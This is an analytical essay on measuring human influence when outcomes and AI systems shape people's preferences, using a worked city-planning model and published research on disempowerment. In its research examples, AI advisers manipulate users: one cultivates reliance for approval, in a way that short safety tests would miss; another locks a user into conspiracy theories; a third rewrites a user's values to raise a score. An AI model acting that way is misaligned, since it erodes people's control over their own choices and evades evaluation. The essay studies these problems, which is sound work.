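# Measuring human influence when outcomes and AI systems shape what people want

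## What happens to a measure of influence when preferences are themselves shaped

People have influence over an outcome to the extent that it would be different if they wanted something different. Residents have influence over how much street space their city council gives cars if the council would give cars less space when residents wanted fewer cars, and more when they wanted more. If the council would do the same thing either way, residents have no influence over it, even if they all love the result. Influence in this sense is a sensitivity, calculated by dividing the change in the outcome by the change in what people want. If residents come to want 10 percentage points less street space for cars, and the council gives cars 8 points less as a result, the residents' influence is 0.8.

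The definition works well as long as residents' wishes form independently of the council, but it becomes less reliable when the council's decisions, or an AI system that writes its leaflets, change what residents want. Outcomes may then be close to residents' wishes because the wishes changed. Economists and philosophers have worried about this for decades, and it has recently become a practical problem for researchers who want to track how much influence humans keep as AI systems take over more of the work of running a society.

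### Influence, luck and why anyone wants to measure them

Political theorists have long used the counterfactual idea. In *Popular Rule in Schumpeter's Democracy*, Ingham (2016) says the people control policy if the government would enact whatever policy they collectively wanted. His example is an autocrat who can fire the head of the central bank. The banker wants to keep his job, so he adopts whatever monetary policy he thinks the autocrat wants, which gives the autocrat control over monetary policy. The autocrat has this control even if he finds the subject dull and has no opinion on it, because the banker would follow his opinion as soon as he formed one. Ingham treats control as either present or absent, while sensitivity is the same idea measured by degree.

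*Power and luck* (2012) describes how the political theorist Brian Barry distinguished having power from getting what you want. Barry defines luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as how much trying increases that probability. Someone whose tastes happen to match the ruling party's is lucky, but may have no power. Barry would measure a person's power by how many unfavourable distributions of other people's preferences they could face and still be decisive. A satisfaction survey cannot separate luck from power because it measures congruence, the match between outcomes and the preferences people hold at that moment, which can come from luck as easily as from influence.

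The recent interest in measurement comes largely from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that humanity could lose control of its civilisation without any AI system seizing it. The paper attributes the fact that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well today to two things. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The second is that these systems cannot run without people. Labour receives roughly 60% of US GDP, consumer spending accounts for about 70% of it, and a government that relies on its citizens' taxes has reason to keep them productive. If AI replaced the workers, officials and soldiers, the second reason would disappear. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and so have less need to listen to them.

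The loss of human influence may not look like a catastrophe while it is happening. GDP could be growing fast and public services could be excellent, so Kulveit and colleagues want ways to detect and measure the loss. They suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the proportion of popular content that humans create, and the complexity of legislation, as a proxy for whether humans can still understand it. They also acknowledge that many of these social systems have no external reference point to measure against.

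Most of these candidates track how much AI a society uses, but a society can use AI heavily without losing influence. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of programmers who all have AI write all of their code. They may have lost something important, or they may simply be getting more done. The post also offers a test for any definition of influence. In it, an AI hands you a remote control to the universe without telling you what the buttons do. The universe responds to every button you press, but not to what you want, because you don't know which button would bring that about. Defining influence as sensitivity to preferences, rather than to actions, leads to the sensible conclusion that you have no influence in this case.

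Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" to mean the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want. But a footnote to their discussion of culture says that culture shapes human preferences as well as reflecting them. If AI systems produce and distribute more and more of the culture, and that culture changes what people want, a society could become better aligned in this sense while people have less and less influence over where it is heading. They reply that one can still analyse how cultural patterns affect human welfare. That is true, but such an analysis doesn't measure influence, which is what they fear people will lose.

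### Where preferences come from

Economists usually avoid the problem by taking tastes as given. They call a preference exogenous if it comes from outside what they are studying, and endogenous if it is partly caused by the outcomes or systems whose responsiveness is being studied. Which label applies depends on the study. For example, a taste for strong coffee that someone picked up from their parents is exogenous in a study of supermarkets but endogenous in a study of families.

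Calling a preference endogenous is not a criticism of it. In *The Classical Doctrine of Democracy*, a chapter first published in 1942, Schumpeter (2006) notes that producers who campaigned for attractive shoes may have done much to create the desire for them. He still considers shoes a genuine want, and one that long experience has cleared of much of the foolishness that may have surrounded it at first. Schumpeter grants that all wants are products of a social environment, including past propaganda. He claims only that an economist explaining today's prices can treat current wants as given.

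A preference can become endogenous in at least three ways. The oldest in the literature is adaptation to what is available, which the social theorist Jon Elster called adaptive preference formation. His *Sour grapes* (1982) builds on the fable of a hungry fox who cannot reach a bunch of grapes and concludes that they are sour. Elster was criticizing the form of utilitarianism that judges social arrangements by how well they satisfy individual wants. A utilitarian of this kind has to say that the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes, since he thinks them sour anyway. Yet he thinks them sour only because he is convinced he can't have them. Elster therefore asks why want satisfaction should settle a social choice if the process that shaped the wants had already pre-empted that choice. He repeats the question in almost the same words in his later book, *Sour grapes* (2016).

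Two details of the fable matter for measurement. One is that the fox makes a factual mistake about the grapes, and he didn't need to. He could have stopped wanting grapes while knowing perfectly well that they were ripe, and the utilitarian's accounts would look the same. The other is that the fable has no villain. Nobody talks the fox out of anything; the height of the vine is enough. (Whether there is anything wrong with a preference that forms this way is a separate dispute.)

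Schumpeter thought persuasion accounted for most of what passes for public opinion. He argued that politicians, economic interests and idealists can fashion the will of the people, and within very wide limits create it, by the methods of commercial advertising. He thought these methods had more scope in politics than in commerce, because customers who smoke a bad cigarette eventually find out that it is bad, while voters cannot try out a war at their leisure and with little at stake. To the extent that persuaders succeed, the people's will becomes "the product and not the motive power of the political process". Schumpeter supports this mostly with personal impressions, as Ingham notes, and he had a very low opinion of the average voter. Still, persuaders can shape what voters want, even if he exaggerated how often this happens.

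*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) applies the worry to AI. An AI system can influence a person's choices by recommending, persuading and rearranging the options, while also responding to those choices. The choices are then no longer independent evidence of what is good for the person, and the system may get very good at satisfying wants it helped create.

Selecting what people see can change their preferences without anyone making an argument. A recommender system, the software that decides which items to show a user, works this way. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2018) studies a deliberately simple example with one reader and one news aggregator. The reader's opinion on an issue is a number between −1 and 1, and every article is either in favour (+1) or against (−1). After each article,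 the reader's new opinion is a weighted average of their initial opinion, their opinion just before reading it and the article's position.

The probability of a click is one half plus half the product of the reader's opinion and the article's position. A reader with a mild lean of 0.2 therefore clicks on 60% of favourable articles and 40% of unfavourable ones. The aggregator cannot observe opinions and is not built to favour either side. It counts clicks, mostly shows the side with the higher click rate, and occasionally shows the other side to recheck its rate.

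In the simulations and the mathematical analysis, personalised recommendations tend to make opinions more extreme, and more extreme readers click more. By the formula above, a reader who has drifted from 0.2 to 0.8 clicks on 90% of favourable articles. The aggregator's score has gone up partly because the reader has become easier to please. Rossi and colleagues also assume that a headline moves the reader whether or not they click on it, so the reader's liking for agreeable news can bias their opinion only through what the aggregator learns to show them. Adding randomness to the recommendations weakens the effect but also reduces clicks. The study included no real readers, so it shows that the loop can produce extreme opinions but not how often it does.

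### A model with two equations

The following model uses invented numbers to illustrate how shaping people's preferences affects a measure of influence. Readers can check the arithmetic with a pocket calculator.

Suppose an outcome is measured on a scale from 0 to 100, such as the percentage of a city's street space that goes to cars. Let p(t) be what the residents collectively want at step t, and y(t) what they get. Let m be the point towards which the system's planning software, officials and campaigns all push, whether or not anybody designed them to. The outcome y(t) is a compromise between p(t) and m.

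y(t) = a·p(t) + (1−a)·m

The weight a, which lies between 0 and 1, is how much the outcome responds to what residents want right now. At a = 1 they get exactly what they want, and at a = 0 they get m regardless.

The second equation moves the preferences.

p(t+1) = (1−c−s)·p(t) + c·y(t) + s·m

Here c is the rate of adaptation and s is the rate of persuasion. In each step, adaptation moves residents' preferences a fraction c of the way toward what residents have, and persuasion moves those preferences a fraction s of the way toward m. The remaining weight, 1 − c − s, stays on what residents already wanted. Neither c nor s can be negative, and their sum cannot exceed 1.

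The notation has no separate symbol for selection. A feed that shows residents mostly material in favour of m affects p as a campaign would, so it belongs under s. The aggregator that Rossi and colleagues describe seeks clicks instead. It has no fixed target and can push two readers in opposite directions, depending on which way each one leaned. A single collective p with a single m cannot represent these opposite shifts.

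To see where preferences end up, measure everything from m. Subtracting m from both sides of the first equation gives

y(t) − m = a·(p(t) − m)

so the outcome always sits a fraction a of the way from m to the current preference. Subtracting m from the second equation gives

p(t+1) − m = (1−c−s)·(p(t) − m) + c·(y(t) − m)

Now replace y(t) − m with a·(p(t) − m) and collect the terms:

p(t+1) − m = [1 − s − c(1−a)]·(p(t) − m)

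Each step therefore multiplies the distance between the preference and m by r = 1 − s − c(1−a). After t steps, a fraction r^t of the original distance is left.

Persuasion counts in full in this factor, but adaptation is multiplied by (1−a), because people who get nearly everything they want have almost nothing to adapt to. At a = 1, the outcome already matches their preferences, so adapting to it changes nothing. An unresponsive system therefore harms residents in two ways. They get less of what they want today, and their preferences can drift toward what they get instead.

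Suppose residents start out wanting 70% of the street for cars and the system favours 20%. Let a = 0.8, c = 0.1 and s = 0.08, so r = 1 − 0.08 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.90. The first outcome is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 60, and the next preference is 0.82 × 70 + 0.1 × 60 + 0.08 × 20 = 65. The distance from m falls from 50 to 45, which is a factor of 0.90, equal to r. Further steps give the following path.

| Step | Preference p | Outcome y | Mismatch between p and y | Distance of y from the original 70 |
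|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0 | 60.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 49.5 | 43.6 | 5.9 | 26.4 |
| 10 | 37.4 | 33.9 | 3.5 | 36.1 |
| 15 | 30.3 | 28.2 | 2.1 | 41.8 |
| 20 | 26.1 | 24.9 | 1.2 | 45.1 |

The last two columns move in opposite directions. By step 20, the gap between the outcome and what residents currently want has fallen from 10 points to 1.2, while the gap between the outcome and what they wanted at the start has grown to about 45. A pollster arriving at step 20 would find residents content, because they want about 26% of the street for cars and have about 25%.

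Watching the whole period instead of the final poll does not help much. Between step 0 and step 20, opinion falls by 43.9 points and the outcome by 35.1, and in every step the outcome moves 0.8 points for each point of opinion. An analyst with those two series would probably report that the government follows its public closely. That would be correct within each step, but it would leave out that the public is following m.

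In this case, persuasion causes most of the change in preferences. With adaptation alone (s = 0), r would be 0.98 and residents would still want about 53% after 20 steps. With persuasion alone (c = 0), r would be 0.92 and they would end up at about 29%. Adaptation is slow here because the city is fairly responsive. If a were 0.2 instead of 0.8, adaptation with the same c would move preferences towards m as strongly as persuasion does.

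This model also has nothing to hold back the drift. In Rossi and colleagues' model, a permanent pull draws the reader back towards their initial opinion. With a similar pull, the residents' preference would settle somewhere between 70 and 20 instead of eventually reaching 20. How far it moved would depend on the strength of the pull, which this example doesn't specify.

A second simplification is that *a* never changes. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) considers the opposite case, where a person's goals stay fixed while their influence over events weakens. In its model, some fraction of a person's behaviour follows an AI adviser's messages, and those messages can raise that fraction. In Oberman's example, a driver stops checking an assistant's directions because they are usually right. A year later, the driver still wants to reach the same place but cannot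 reconstruct the route alone.

Oberman also shows that an adviser can have a reason to cultivate this reliance without any hostile aim. If its reward is the user's approval in each round, building up reliance early earns it more approval overall, provided the relationship lasts long enough. In his worked example, the adviser's best policy is to leave reliance alone in sessions of fifteen rounds but cultivate it in sessions of sixteen. He measures the person's loss by what they wanted at the beginning and leaves drift in wants to future work. In terms of the city, Oberman lets a fall and holds p fixed, while the two equations above hold a fixed and let p change. In a real society, both changes could easily happen at once.

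### Two tests that disagree

To measure the residents' influence under this definition, we change what they want and see what happens to the outcome. We can do this in two ways, which give very different answers.

The held-fixed test sets the preference to a different value and keeps it there for the whole period. Suppose residents want 80 rather than 70 and keep wanting 80 for twenty steps, regardless of what they live with or what anyone tells them. They get 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68, while residents who keep wanting 70 get 60. A ten-point difference in preference produces an eight-point difference in outcome, so influence is 0.8. The test gives the same result after any number of steps and for any values of c and s, because the second equation has no effect while p is held fixed.

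The feedback test shifts the preference once, at the start, and then lets it evolve. Residents who begin at 80 are 60 points from m instead of 50. After twenty steps they want 27.3% and get 25.8%, while residents who began at 70 get 24.9%. The ten-point difference at the start has become a difference of about one point in what residents get, so influence is about 0.10. Influence after t steps is a·r^t, which gives 0.47 after five steps and 0.28 after ten, so the result depends on when it is measured.

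If nothing shapes preferences, c and s are both zero, r is 1, and the two tests agree at every horizon, so any disagreement between them comes from shaped preferences.

The two numbers can both be right. Ingham gives a closely matching example, in which an autocrat asks his adviser what a policy would do to unemployment, and the adviser is persuasive enough to convince him of anything. Ingham says the autocrat still controls whether the policy goes ahead, because it goes ahead if he wills it and doesn't if he doesn't, wherever his will came from. But if the adviser can make him want any policy at all, the adviser controls policy too, through the autocrat.

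The city has the same structure. In the model, when the residents' preference stays fixed, a 10-point change in m moves the outcome by 2 points. When preferences evolve for twenty steps, the same change in m moves the outcome by about 9 points. The residents still influence the outcome as much as before, but m has more influence over what they want.

In a second city, nobody's preferences change and the planners barely listen, so a is 0.1, and c and s are zero. The residents want 70% for cars and get 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 20 = 25%, almost the same outcome as the first city reaches at step 20. The feedback test gives 0.10 for both cities, but congruence differs widely, with a mismatch of 45 points in the second city and 1.2 in the first. The first city also scores higher on the held-fixed test, 0.8 to 0.1. Anyone who still holds the original view about cars has equal reason to be unhappy in either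 city, though in the first, few others would share that view.

The first city has circular responsiveness, which is congruence that arises because something moved preferences towards the outcome. The outcome went from 60 to 25, away from the 70 that residents originally wanted, and the mismatch shrank only because their preferences moved even further in the same direction. In Barry's terms, the residents have become luckier, in the sense that they now want something close to what they would have got without any say. If the planners had ignored them completely, they would have got 20 at either step, which was 50 points from what they wanted at step 0 but only 6 points away at step 20.

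The equations can't show whether the residents have lost anything. A persuasion rate of 0.08 could represent a dishonest advertising campaign or accurate leaflets about traffic and asthma. An adaptation rate of 0.1 could represent resignation or people discovering that they like a quiet street. The path and the results of both tests are the same in every case. A low score on the feedback test shows that the residents' starting view has stopped mattering much, which is bad only if it should have kept mattering.

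### Four positions

People disagree about how to measure influence because they disagree about which preferences should count, and there are four main positions. The first is to hold preferences fixed, so that the residents' influence is 0.8 and any change in their wishes is a separate matter. The second is to let preferences respond to outcomes. Its supporters argue that people learn from what they live with, and that freezing their wishes would tie them to views they have outgrown. The third is to compare what residents want now with what they would have come to want without some specified influence, such as the campaign, and to count only the difference that the system caused. The fourth is to stop looking for the correct preference and instead examine how residents came to want a city with 26% of its streets for cars, or whether they could still have had a city with 70% if they had wanted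 it.

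## The case for holding preferences fixed

The feedback test gives the same score to two cities with different problems. In the first, a campaign changes what residents want, and making the planners more responsive would do little to help. The second city's planners barely listen, and banning campaigns would do nothing to fix that. A reformer can't tell from this score which problem a city has, but she can if preferences are held fixed, because the first city then scores 0.8 and the second 0.1.

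The best reason to hold preferences fixed is that the number then describes only the link from what people want to what they get. It is the same whether people got their wants from a traffic study, a frightening advertisement or ten years of living next to a bus lane. The analyst also doesn't have to decide whether the campaign's leaflets were education or propaganda. People who disagree about that can still agree that the planners score 0.8, which helps if people with opposed politics have to trust the measure.

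### Direct and total effects

Statisticians who study causes already have names for the two kinds of comparison. They call the thing that someone changes the treatment, and anything that lies between the treatment and the outcome a mediator. The total effect is the difference the treatment makes when the mediators are free to respond. As *Nonparametric inference for interventional effects with multiple mediators* (2020) puts it formally, they take whatever values they would naturally have under each treatment. The controlled direct effect is the difference the treatment makes while someone sets the mediator to a chosen value and keeps it there. With slightly different letters, the definition in *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) is

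CDE(k) = E[Y(1, k) − Y(0, k)]

where Y(1, k) is the outcome with the treatment and the mediator set to k, Y(0, k) is the outcome without the treatment and the mediator also set to k, and E is an average over people.

In the first city, the treatment is the planners' favoured point m and the mediator is the residents' preference. A 10-point change in m has a controlled direct effect of 2 points, as found earlier with the preference held fixed, and a total effect of 9 points when preferences evolve for twenty steps. The 7-point difference comes from the residents' preference moving closer to the new m.

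The tests of the residents' own influence work in a similar way, with their starting preference as the treatment and their later preferences as the mediators. The feedback test measures the total effect of the starting preference. The held-fixed test sets the later preferences by hand, much as a controlled direct effect would, but it sets them to 80 in one world and 70 in the other. If both worlds used the same value, the starting preference would have no effect, because in this model it affects outcomes only through later preferences. The held-fixed test therefore measures the effect that a difference in preferences would have if it never shrank.

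One warning from the statistics carries over, which is that the result can depend on where you hold the variable. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (2020) points out that there are as many controlled direct effects as there are values of the mediator. You can't see this in the city's equations, because a point of opinion is worth 0.8 points of street wherever you start. But if the council treated every wish below 40% as 40%, moving the residents' fixed preference from 70 to 80 would still give 0.8 per point, while moving it from 20 to 30 would give zero.

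The other warning is that it must be clear what holding the variable fixed would involve. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), a review of work by one of this field's founders, says that in many contexts there is no clear intervention on the mediator, which makes the comparison meaningless. Keeping a city at 80 for twenty steps could mean silencing the campaign, paying people not to change their minds, or replacing the residents who do. Each of these would probably affect the council in other ways too. The problem is much smaller for software, because a tester can give the planning system the same survey result at every step and record its plans.

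### Queen Alice's dinner

One way to avoid depending on a single pair of wishes is to average over many. The AI safety researcher Max Harms does this in a formula for what he calls local power, the power that a person with particular values has in particular circumstances. He developed it while looking for a mathematical account of corrigibility, the property of an AI system that keeps itself open to correction by the people in charge of it. In outline, the formula is

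local power(x, v) = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)]

Here x is the person's environment and v is their actual values, which give every possible outcome a score. The first term uses an alternative set of values, v′, drawn at random from a distribution Q. The person chooses an action according to v, but everything else about them, such as their body language, reflects v′. The resulting outcome is d. In the second term, the person also chooses their action according to v′, and the outcome is d′. The formula scores both outcomes by v, so the difference is what the person gains, by their own standards, from acting on their own values instead of random ones.

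In Harms's example, servants bring Queen Alice her dinner. On a scale from −100 to 100, she rates pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. The servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other dishes 15% of the time. Pizza therefore arrives with a probability of 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.645, and cake and broccoli with a probability of 0.1775 each, for an average score of 44.5. If she ordered according to random tastes, each dish would be equally likely, and the average would be (80 + 10 − 50)/3 = 13.3. Her local power is the difference, about 31.

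| Servants | Average score of her real dinners | First term | Second term | Local power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring what she orders 70% of the time | 44.5 | 44.5 | 13.3 | 31.2 |
| Always bring what she orders | 70 | 70 | 13.3 | 56.7 |
| Ignore her orders and read her tastes from her body language | 80 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 0 |

Reliable servants raise her local power to about 56, as Harms rounds it. The servants in the last row serve her best, bringing pizza every night, but they leave her with no power because nothing she does changes what they bring.

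Those same servants would get full marks on the held-fixed test, since a queen with different tastes would get a different dinner. Harms's formula is stricter because it counts only the influence people have through their actions. It also gives zero for the remote control with unlabelled buttons. Whether the extra strictness is right for a whole society is debatable. A government that read its citizens' minds and always complied would be very responsive, but the citizens would have no way to correct it if it misread them.

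Alice's measured power depends heavily on the choice of Q. Harms uses a distribution that ignores her environment and gives more weight to simpler sets of values. A perhaps more natural distribution, based on the tastes she could plausibly have had given her upbringing and surroundings, can lower her score even when her servants are just as obedient. Suppose those surroundings make pizza the favourite in 90% of the draws, and cake and broccoli in 5% each. With reliable servants, the second term then rises from 13.3 to 61.5, and her local power falls from 56.7 to 8.5. If her surroundings completely determined her tastes, v′ would always equal v, the two terms would cancel, and she would score zero even with perfectly obedient servants.

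When Alice's power is positive, an AI system that tried to maximise this version of the number could raise it by making her tastes more random. Harms considers such a system a terrible thing to build, and avoids the problem by choosing Q in advance. This is a good argument for holding preferences fixed in general. A measure of influence shouldn't go up or down just because someone has made people's wants harder or easier to predict.

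Harms admits that the formula's favouring of simple values is somewhat arbitrary, and any such Q will include wishes that nobody has. The formula also does not separate control from what is at stake. If the kitchen replaced cake and broccoli with two dishes that Alice rates at −100, her local power with reliable servants would rise from 56.7 to 102, although her menu had only got worse. Harms noticed that terrible alternatives raise the score, and he warns against taking his definitions very seriously.

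### A fixed goal and a growing habit

Oberman avoids choosing a distribution like Q altogether. Oberman regards the assumed distribution of goals as the weak point of earlier theorems about AI systems seeking power, and he uses only the utility that the person starts with. His equation for the person's growing reliance on advice is

ε(t+1) = (1 − δ)·ε(t) + η·(1 − ε(t))

In this equation, ε is the share of behaviour that follows the advice, η is how strongly the latest message builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. The factor (1 − ε) slows the growth of reliance as less independent behaviour remains. If η is 0.01 for every message and reliance doesn't fade, a hundred messages raise ε from zero to 63%.

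Oberman measures a person's power by their guaranteed value, which is the best result they can secure if the adviser sends the worst possible messages and the person plans without using them. Suppose that in each round a person can do a hard task they value at 1 or an easy one they value at 0, and that on their own they would always do the hard one. If 30% of their behaviour follows an adviser who could push the easy task, their guaranteed value is 0.7 per round. It is still 0.7 if the adviser always recommends the hard task, because the person couldn't resist if the advice turned bad. Oberman connects this to the republican idea of freedom, under which you are unfree if someone can interfere with you at will, even if they never do.

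His disempowerment index measures something slightly different, how much worse the person is doing:

Dis(t) = V(alone) − E[V(t)]

V(alone) is what the person could have achieved from the start without the adviser, and V(t) is what they can achieve from time t onwards given how the adviser actually behaves. Both use the initial utility. The index is the sum of two losses minus a credit. The first loss comes from having already ended up in a worse situation. The second is the gap between what the person could achieve alone from that situation and what they can now guarantee. The credit is for how much better the adviser does than the worst case. In the example, the index is 0.3 per round with a hostile adviser and zero with a kind one, who earns a credit of 0.3. Someone who cares about influence should therefore also look at the guaranteed value, because the index alone can't distinguish a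 person who is in control from one who depends on a kind adviser.

His adviser starts to cultivate reliance at sixteen rounds and not at fifteen because only then do the later gains in approval outweigh the initial loss. A message that cultivates reliance lowers the adviser's approval by 0.1 now and raises it by 0.01 in each later round, and the adviser values each round at 95% of the one before. If it sends that message in the first round, the later gains are worth 0.097 in a fifteen-round session and 0.102 in a sixteen-round session. The adviser and the person are the same in both. A safety test that used short sessions would therefore find an honest adviser, but the same system could behave differently once people used it for longer.

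The model also distinguishes between two safeguards, neither of which repairs damage that has already happened. A fixed limit on reliance bounds how much of the guarantee the person can lose, but the adviser may still have an incentive to build reliance up to that limit. Wiping the adviser's influence every fifteen rounds removes the incentive, but doesn't limit how much influence a very persuasive adviser could gain within a session.

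The model does not account for changes in what the person wants. Oberman relates this gap to the political theorist Steven Lukes, who described a kind of power that shapes people's wants so that they have no complaint. If the person in the example came to prefer the easy task, a measure fixed at the start would count it as a loss every time they did it. That would be fair if the adviser had worn them down, but less fair if they had discovered that the hard task was a waste of their time.

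### When the first preference becomes the target

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models people whose wants can change. It starts from the Markov decision process, the standard model in AI of step-by-step decisions. This consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores every step. The paper's Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process adds cognitive states, each written θ. A cognitive state covers anything that affects how a person evaluates things, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

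The same event can now get two different scores from the same person at two different times, so a designer has to decide whose score counts. One option is the initial-reward objective, which scores every step by the reward function the person had at the start:

maximise the expected sum, over all steps t, of R_θ₀(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

Here θ₀ is the person's cognitive state at the start, s_t is the state of the world at step t, and a_t is the system's action. Carroll and colleagues show that a system with this objective can still have an incentive to influence what the person comes to want later, even though the objective doesn't depend on those later preferences.

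In one example, an assistant can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If Bob starts out not wanting them, the best policy under the initial-reward objective is to leave him alone. If he starts out as a believer, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories and to pull him back in if he loses interest. This is lock-in, which means keeping people bound to an earlier preference after they have changed their minds or when they otherwise would have. Asking Bob again every few months might not help, because if he is still a believer, he may well say he wants to remain one.

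In a second example, a human and a robot play a cooking game together. The human cares about the score and likes delivering plates, but he comes to enjoy whatever he does. If he happens to drop an onion into a pot while crossing the kitchen, he will like handling onions more and start to prefer a different division of labour. A robot that serves his initial preference has a reason to block his way to the pot, even when the onion would have raised their score.

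Lock-in can also be gentler. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models assistants that pull users towards a record of their past values. At each step, the record closes a fraction λ of the gap to the user's current values, and the assistant pulls the user towards the record with strength α. Experience pulls the user towards the values that suit current conditions with strength w. If conditions change at a steady pace, and leaving out chance and the influence of neighbours, the equations imply that users end up behind by (1 + α/λ)/w times that pace. With α at 0.2 and λ at 0.05, they trail five times as far behind as they would without an assistant. With λ at zero, the record never changes and they keep falling further behind. These results come from equations and simulations, and they depend on the assumption that an assistant that fits its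 user's values more closely also pulls on them more strongly.

Carroll and colleagues also show that a system can serve a person's initial preference by changing the person. They adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he will hate it. Under the initial-reward objective, the assistant's best policy is to talk him into poetry and keep encouraging him forever, while he rates his life at −10 per step. This policy moves him away from the preference it serves. Changing the numbers in the example can make his later unhappiness arbitrarily large.

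It isn't obvious that the assistant has wronged Derek. He wanted to be a poet even at the cost of his happiness, and he got what he wanted. Carroll and colleagues call the policy undesirable, but they say that this is their own judgement and that readers may disagree. Continuing the policy forever seems hard to defend, because Derek's own opinion of his life as a poet never counts.

Supporters of the held-fixed test can reply that these objections apply to a goal, but the test is a measurement. It measures how responsive a council is by setting residents' wishes to 70, then to 80, and comparing the results. Using it doesn't commit anyone to giving residents 70 after they stop wanting it.

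The reply is right, but the test still has a gap. Derek's wishes never change during the test, so an assistant that learns them on the first day and serves them forever would get the same perfect score as one that follows them from day to day. To tell the two apart, the tester has to change his wishes partway through and then hold them fixed again. The assistant that is stuck on the first day's wishes will keep serving the old ones. This variant keeps the method's main advantage, because the tester, not the system, still decides what the person wants at every step.

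### Steering as a second number

No variant of this kind will detect steering, because the tester has deliberately removed the system's effect on what people want. In an extreme version of the city, a is 1, so the planners do exactly what residents wish, and s is 1, so the campaign brings everyone round to m in a single step. The held-fixed test gives this city the highest possible score, although the campaign decides everything after the first step. The score would be dangerous as a target. Harms says that an AI system rewarded only for increasing its user's power, as he defines it, would have no aversion to brainwashing and would completely rewrite the user's values if that raised the score.

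The natural reply is to report steering as a second number. In the original city, residents want about 26% of the street for cars at step 20, and without the campaign they would have wanted about 53%. The city would therefore report an influence of 0.8 and 27 points of steering by the campaign. The city with the deaf planners would report an influence of 0.1 and no steering, and the extreme city would report a perfect 1 and a very large amount of steering. With both numbers, a reader can see what is wrong in each city.

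Harms instead combines his two numbers into one score for corrigibility, multiplying the power that the AI system adds by how similar the user's values are to what they would have been if the system had done nothing. That comparison has its own problems. Multiplying means he doesn't have to decide how much manipulation a given amount of power is worth, and a system has to do well on both counts to get a high score. But, as with the feedback test, someone who sees only the product can't tell which factor is low.

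Subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect gives the second number in the original city because the equations there are so simple. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) advises against this subtraction in general, partly because the controlled effect can depend on the value at which you hold the mediator, even when the treatment doesn't affect the mediator. Suppose the planners can affect the outcome only when residents want less than half of the street for cars. Residents want 30%, nobody changes their mind, and moving m by 10 points moves the outcome by 2. An analyst who held the preference at 70% would find a direct effect of zero and wrongly report 2 points of steering.

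Steering must therefore be measured separately, and the result depends on whom the analyst compares the residents with. The 27-point figure comes from comparing them with people who saw no campaign but still got used to the streets they had. If getting used to the streets also counts as steering, the comparison is with people who still want 70%, which gives 44 points.

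## The case for letting preferences respond to outcomes

The held-fixed test requires residents whose preferences never change, and no city has such residents. People learn how a bus lane affects their commute by living with one. They also argue with neighbours and listen to councillors, and some change their minds.

People also use their influence by changing their minds. Suppose a resident votes for a trial road closure, hates the result and votes to reopen the road. The closure changed what she wanted, and a responsive council then reopened the road. If she had still wanted the closure, the same council would have kept the road closed. A measure that doesn't allow for such changes leaves out much of what makes responsiveness valuable.

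Supporters of this position can choose between two measures, the feedback test and a running match. The running match adds up how well each outcome fits what people want at that moment.

### Representatives who help create their public

Political scientists expect a democratic government to respond to what its citizens want, but their research finds that what citizens want depends heavily on context, such as which proposals politicians make and how they describe them. The political theorist Lisa Disch (2011), in *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation*, calls this conflict the "dilemma of democratic competence". As James Druckman (2013) relates her argument in *Pathologies of Studying Public Opinion, Political Communication, and Democratic Responsiveness*, the messages of competing politicians enable people to form coherent and fairly stable preferences. Citizens' ability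 to know what they want therefore depends on politicians who send those messages for their own purposes.

Disch blames scholars' expectation that people form preferences first and representation then carries them to the government, rather than blaming voters for incompetence. If people have no settled view on an issue before politicians start talking about it, it makes little sense to ask whether the government followed their prior view. She proposes a mobilization conception of representation, in which representing people includes making proposals around which groups form.

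Disch's *Democratic Representation and the Constituency Paradox* cites research finding that political groups form and define their interests in response to top-down proposals. In the city, nobody may be demanding a car-free street outside the primary school until a councillor proposes closing it for an hour each morning. The proposal gives parents who had complained separately about traffic something to support, and shopkeepers something to oppose. A survey taken beforehand would have found no such demand for the council to respond to.

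The Democracy Paradox interview *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership* (2022) opens with the tension between wanting to control our representatives and wanting them to be creative. Under full control, they would be delegates who do what we would have done in their place, whereas creative representatives bring out things in us that we didn't ask for. Disch has some practical experience of this, having sat on the Ann Arbor city council.

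This kind of creativity needs some limit, since propagandists use it too. Disch measures legitimacy by reflexivity, which she treats as a property of the whole system of representation. Roughly, a reflexive system draws out people's objections to how it is shaping them and has to deal with those objections. By this standard, the councillor can campaign for her school street as hard as she likes, as long as opponents can be heard and can get the decision reversed. A campaign that hid rival proposals would do badly even if all its leaflets were accurate.

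The standard seems right within its limits, but it is hard to measure whether it has been met, because people will raise few objections whether a campaign has thoroughly persuaded them or they have nothing to object to.

### When officials follow opinions they made

Druckman accepts most of the same facts but finds them more worrying. He reviews research on responsiveness, meaning how well officials' votes, decisions and speeches agree with public opinion. These studies usually take survey answers as given and compare a government that follows them with one that doesn't. But several decades of other research show that politicians, the media and events shape opinion. A government could therefore persuade its public to support a policy, adopt it, and be rated as responsive. Even knowing whether opinion or policy changed first would not tell us who changed opinion.

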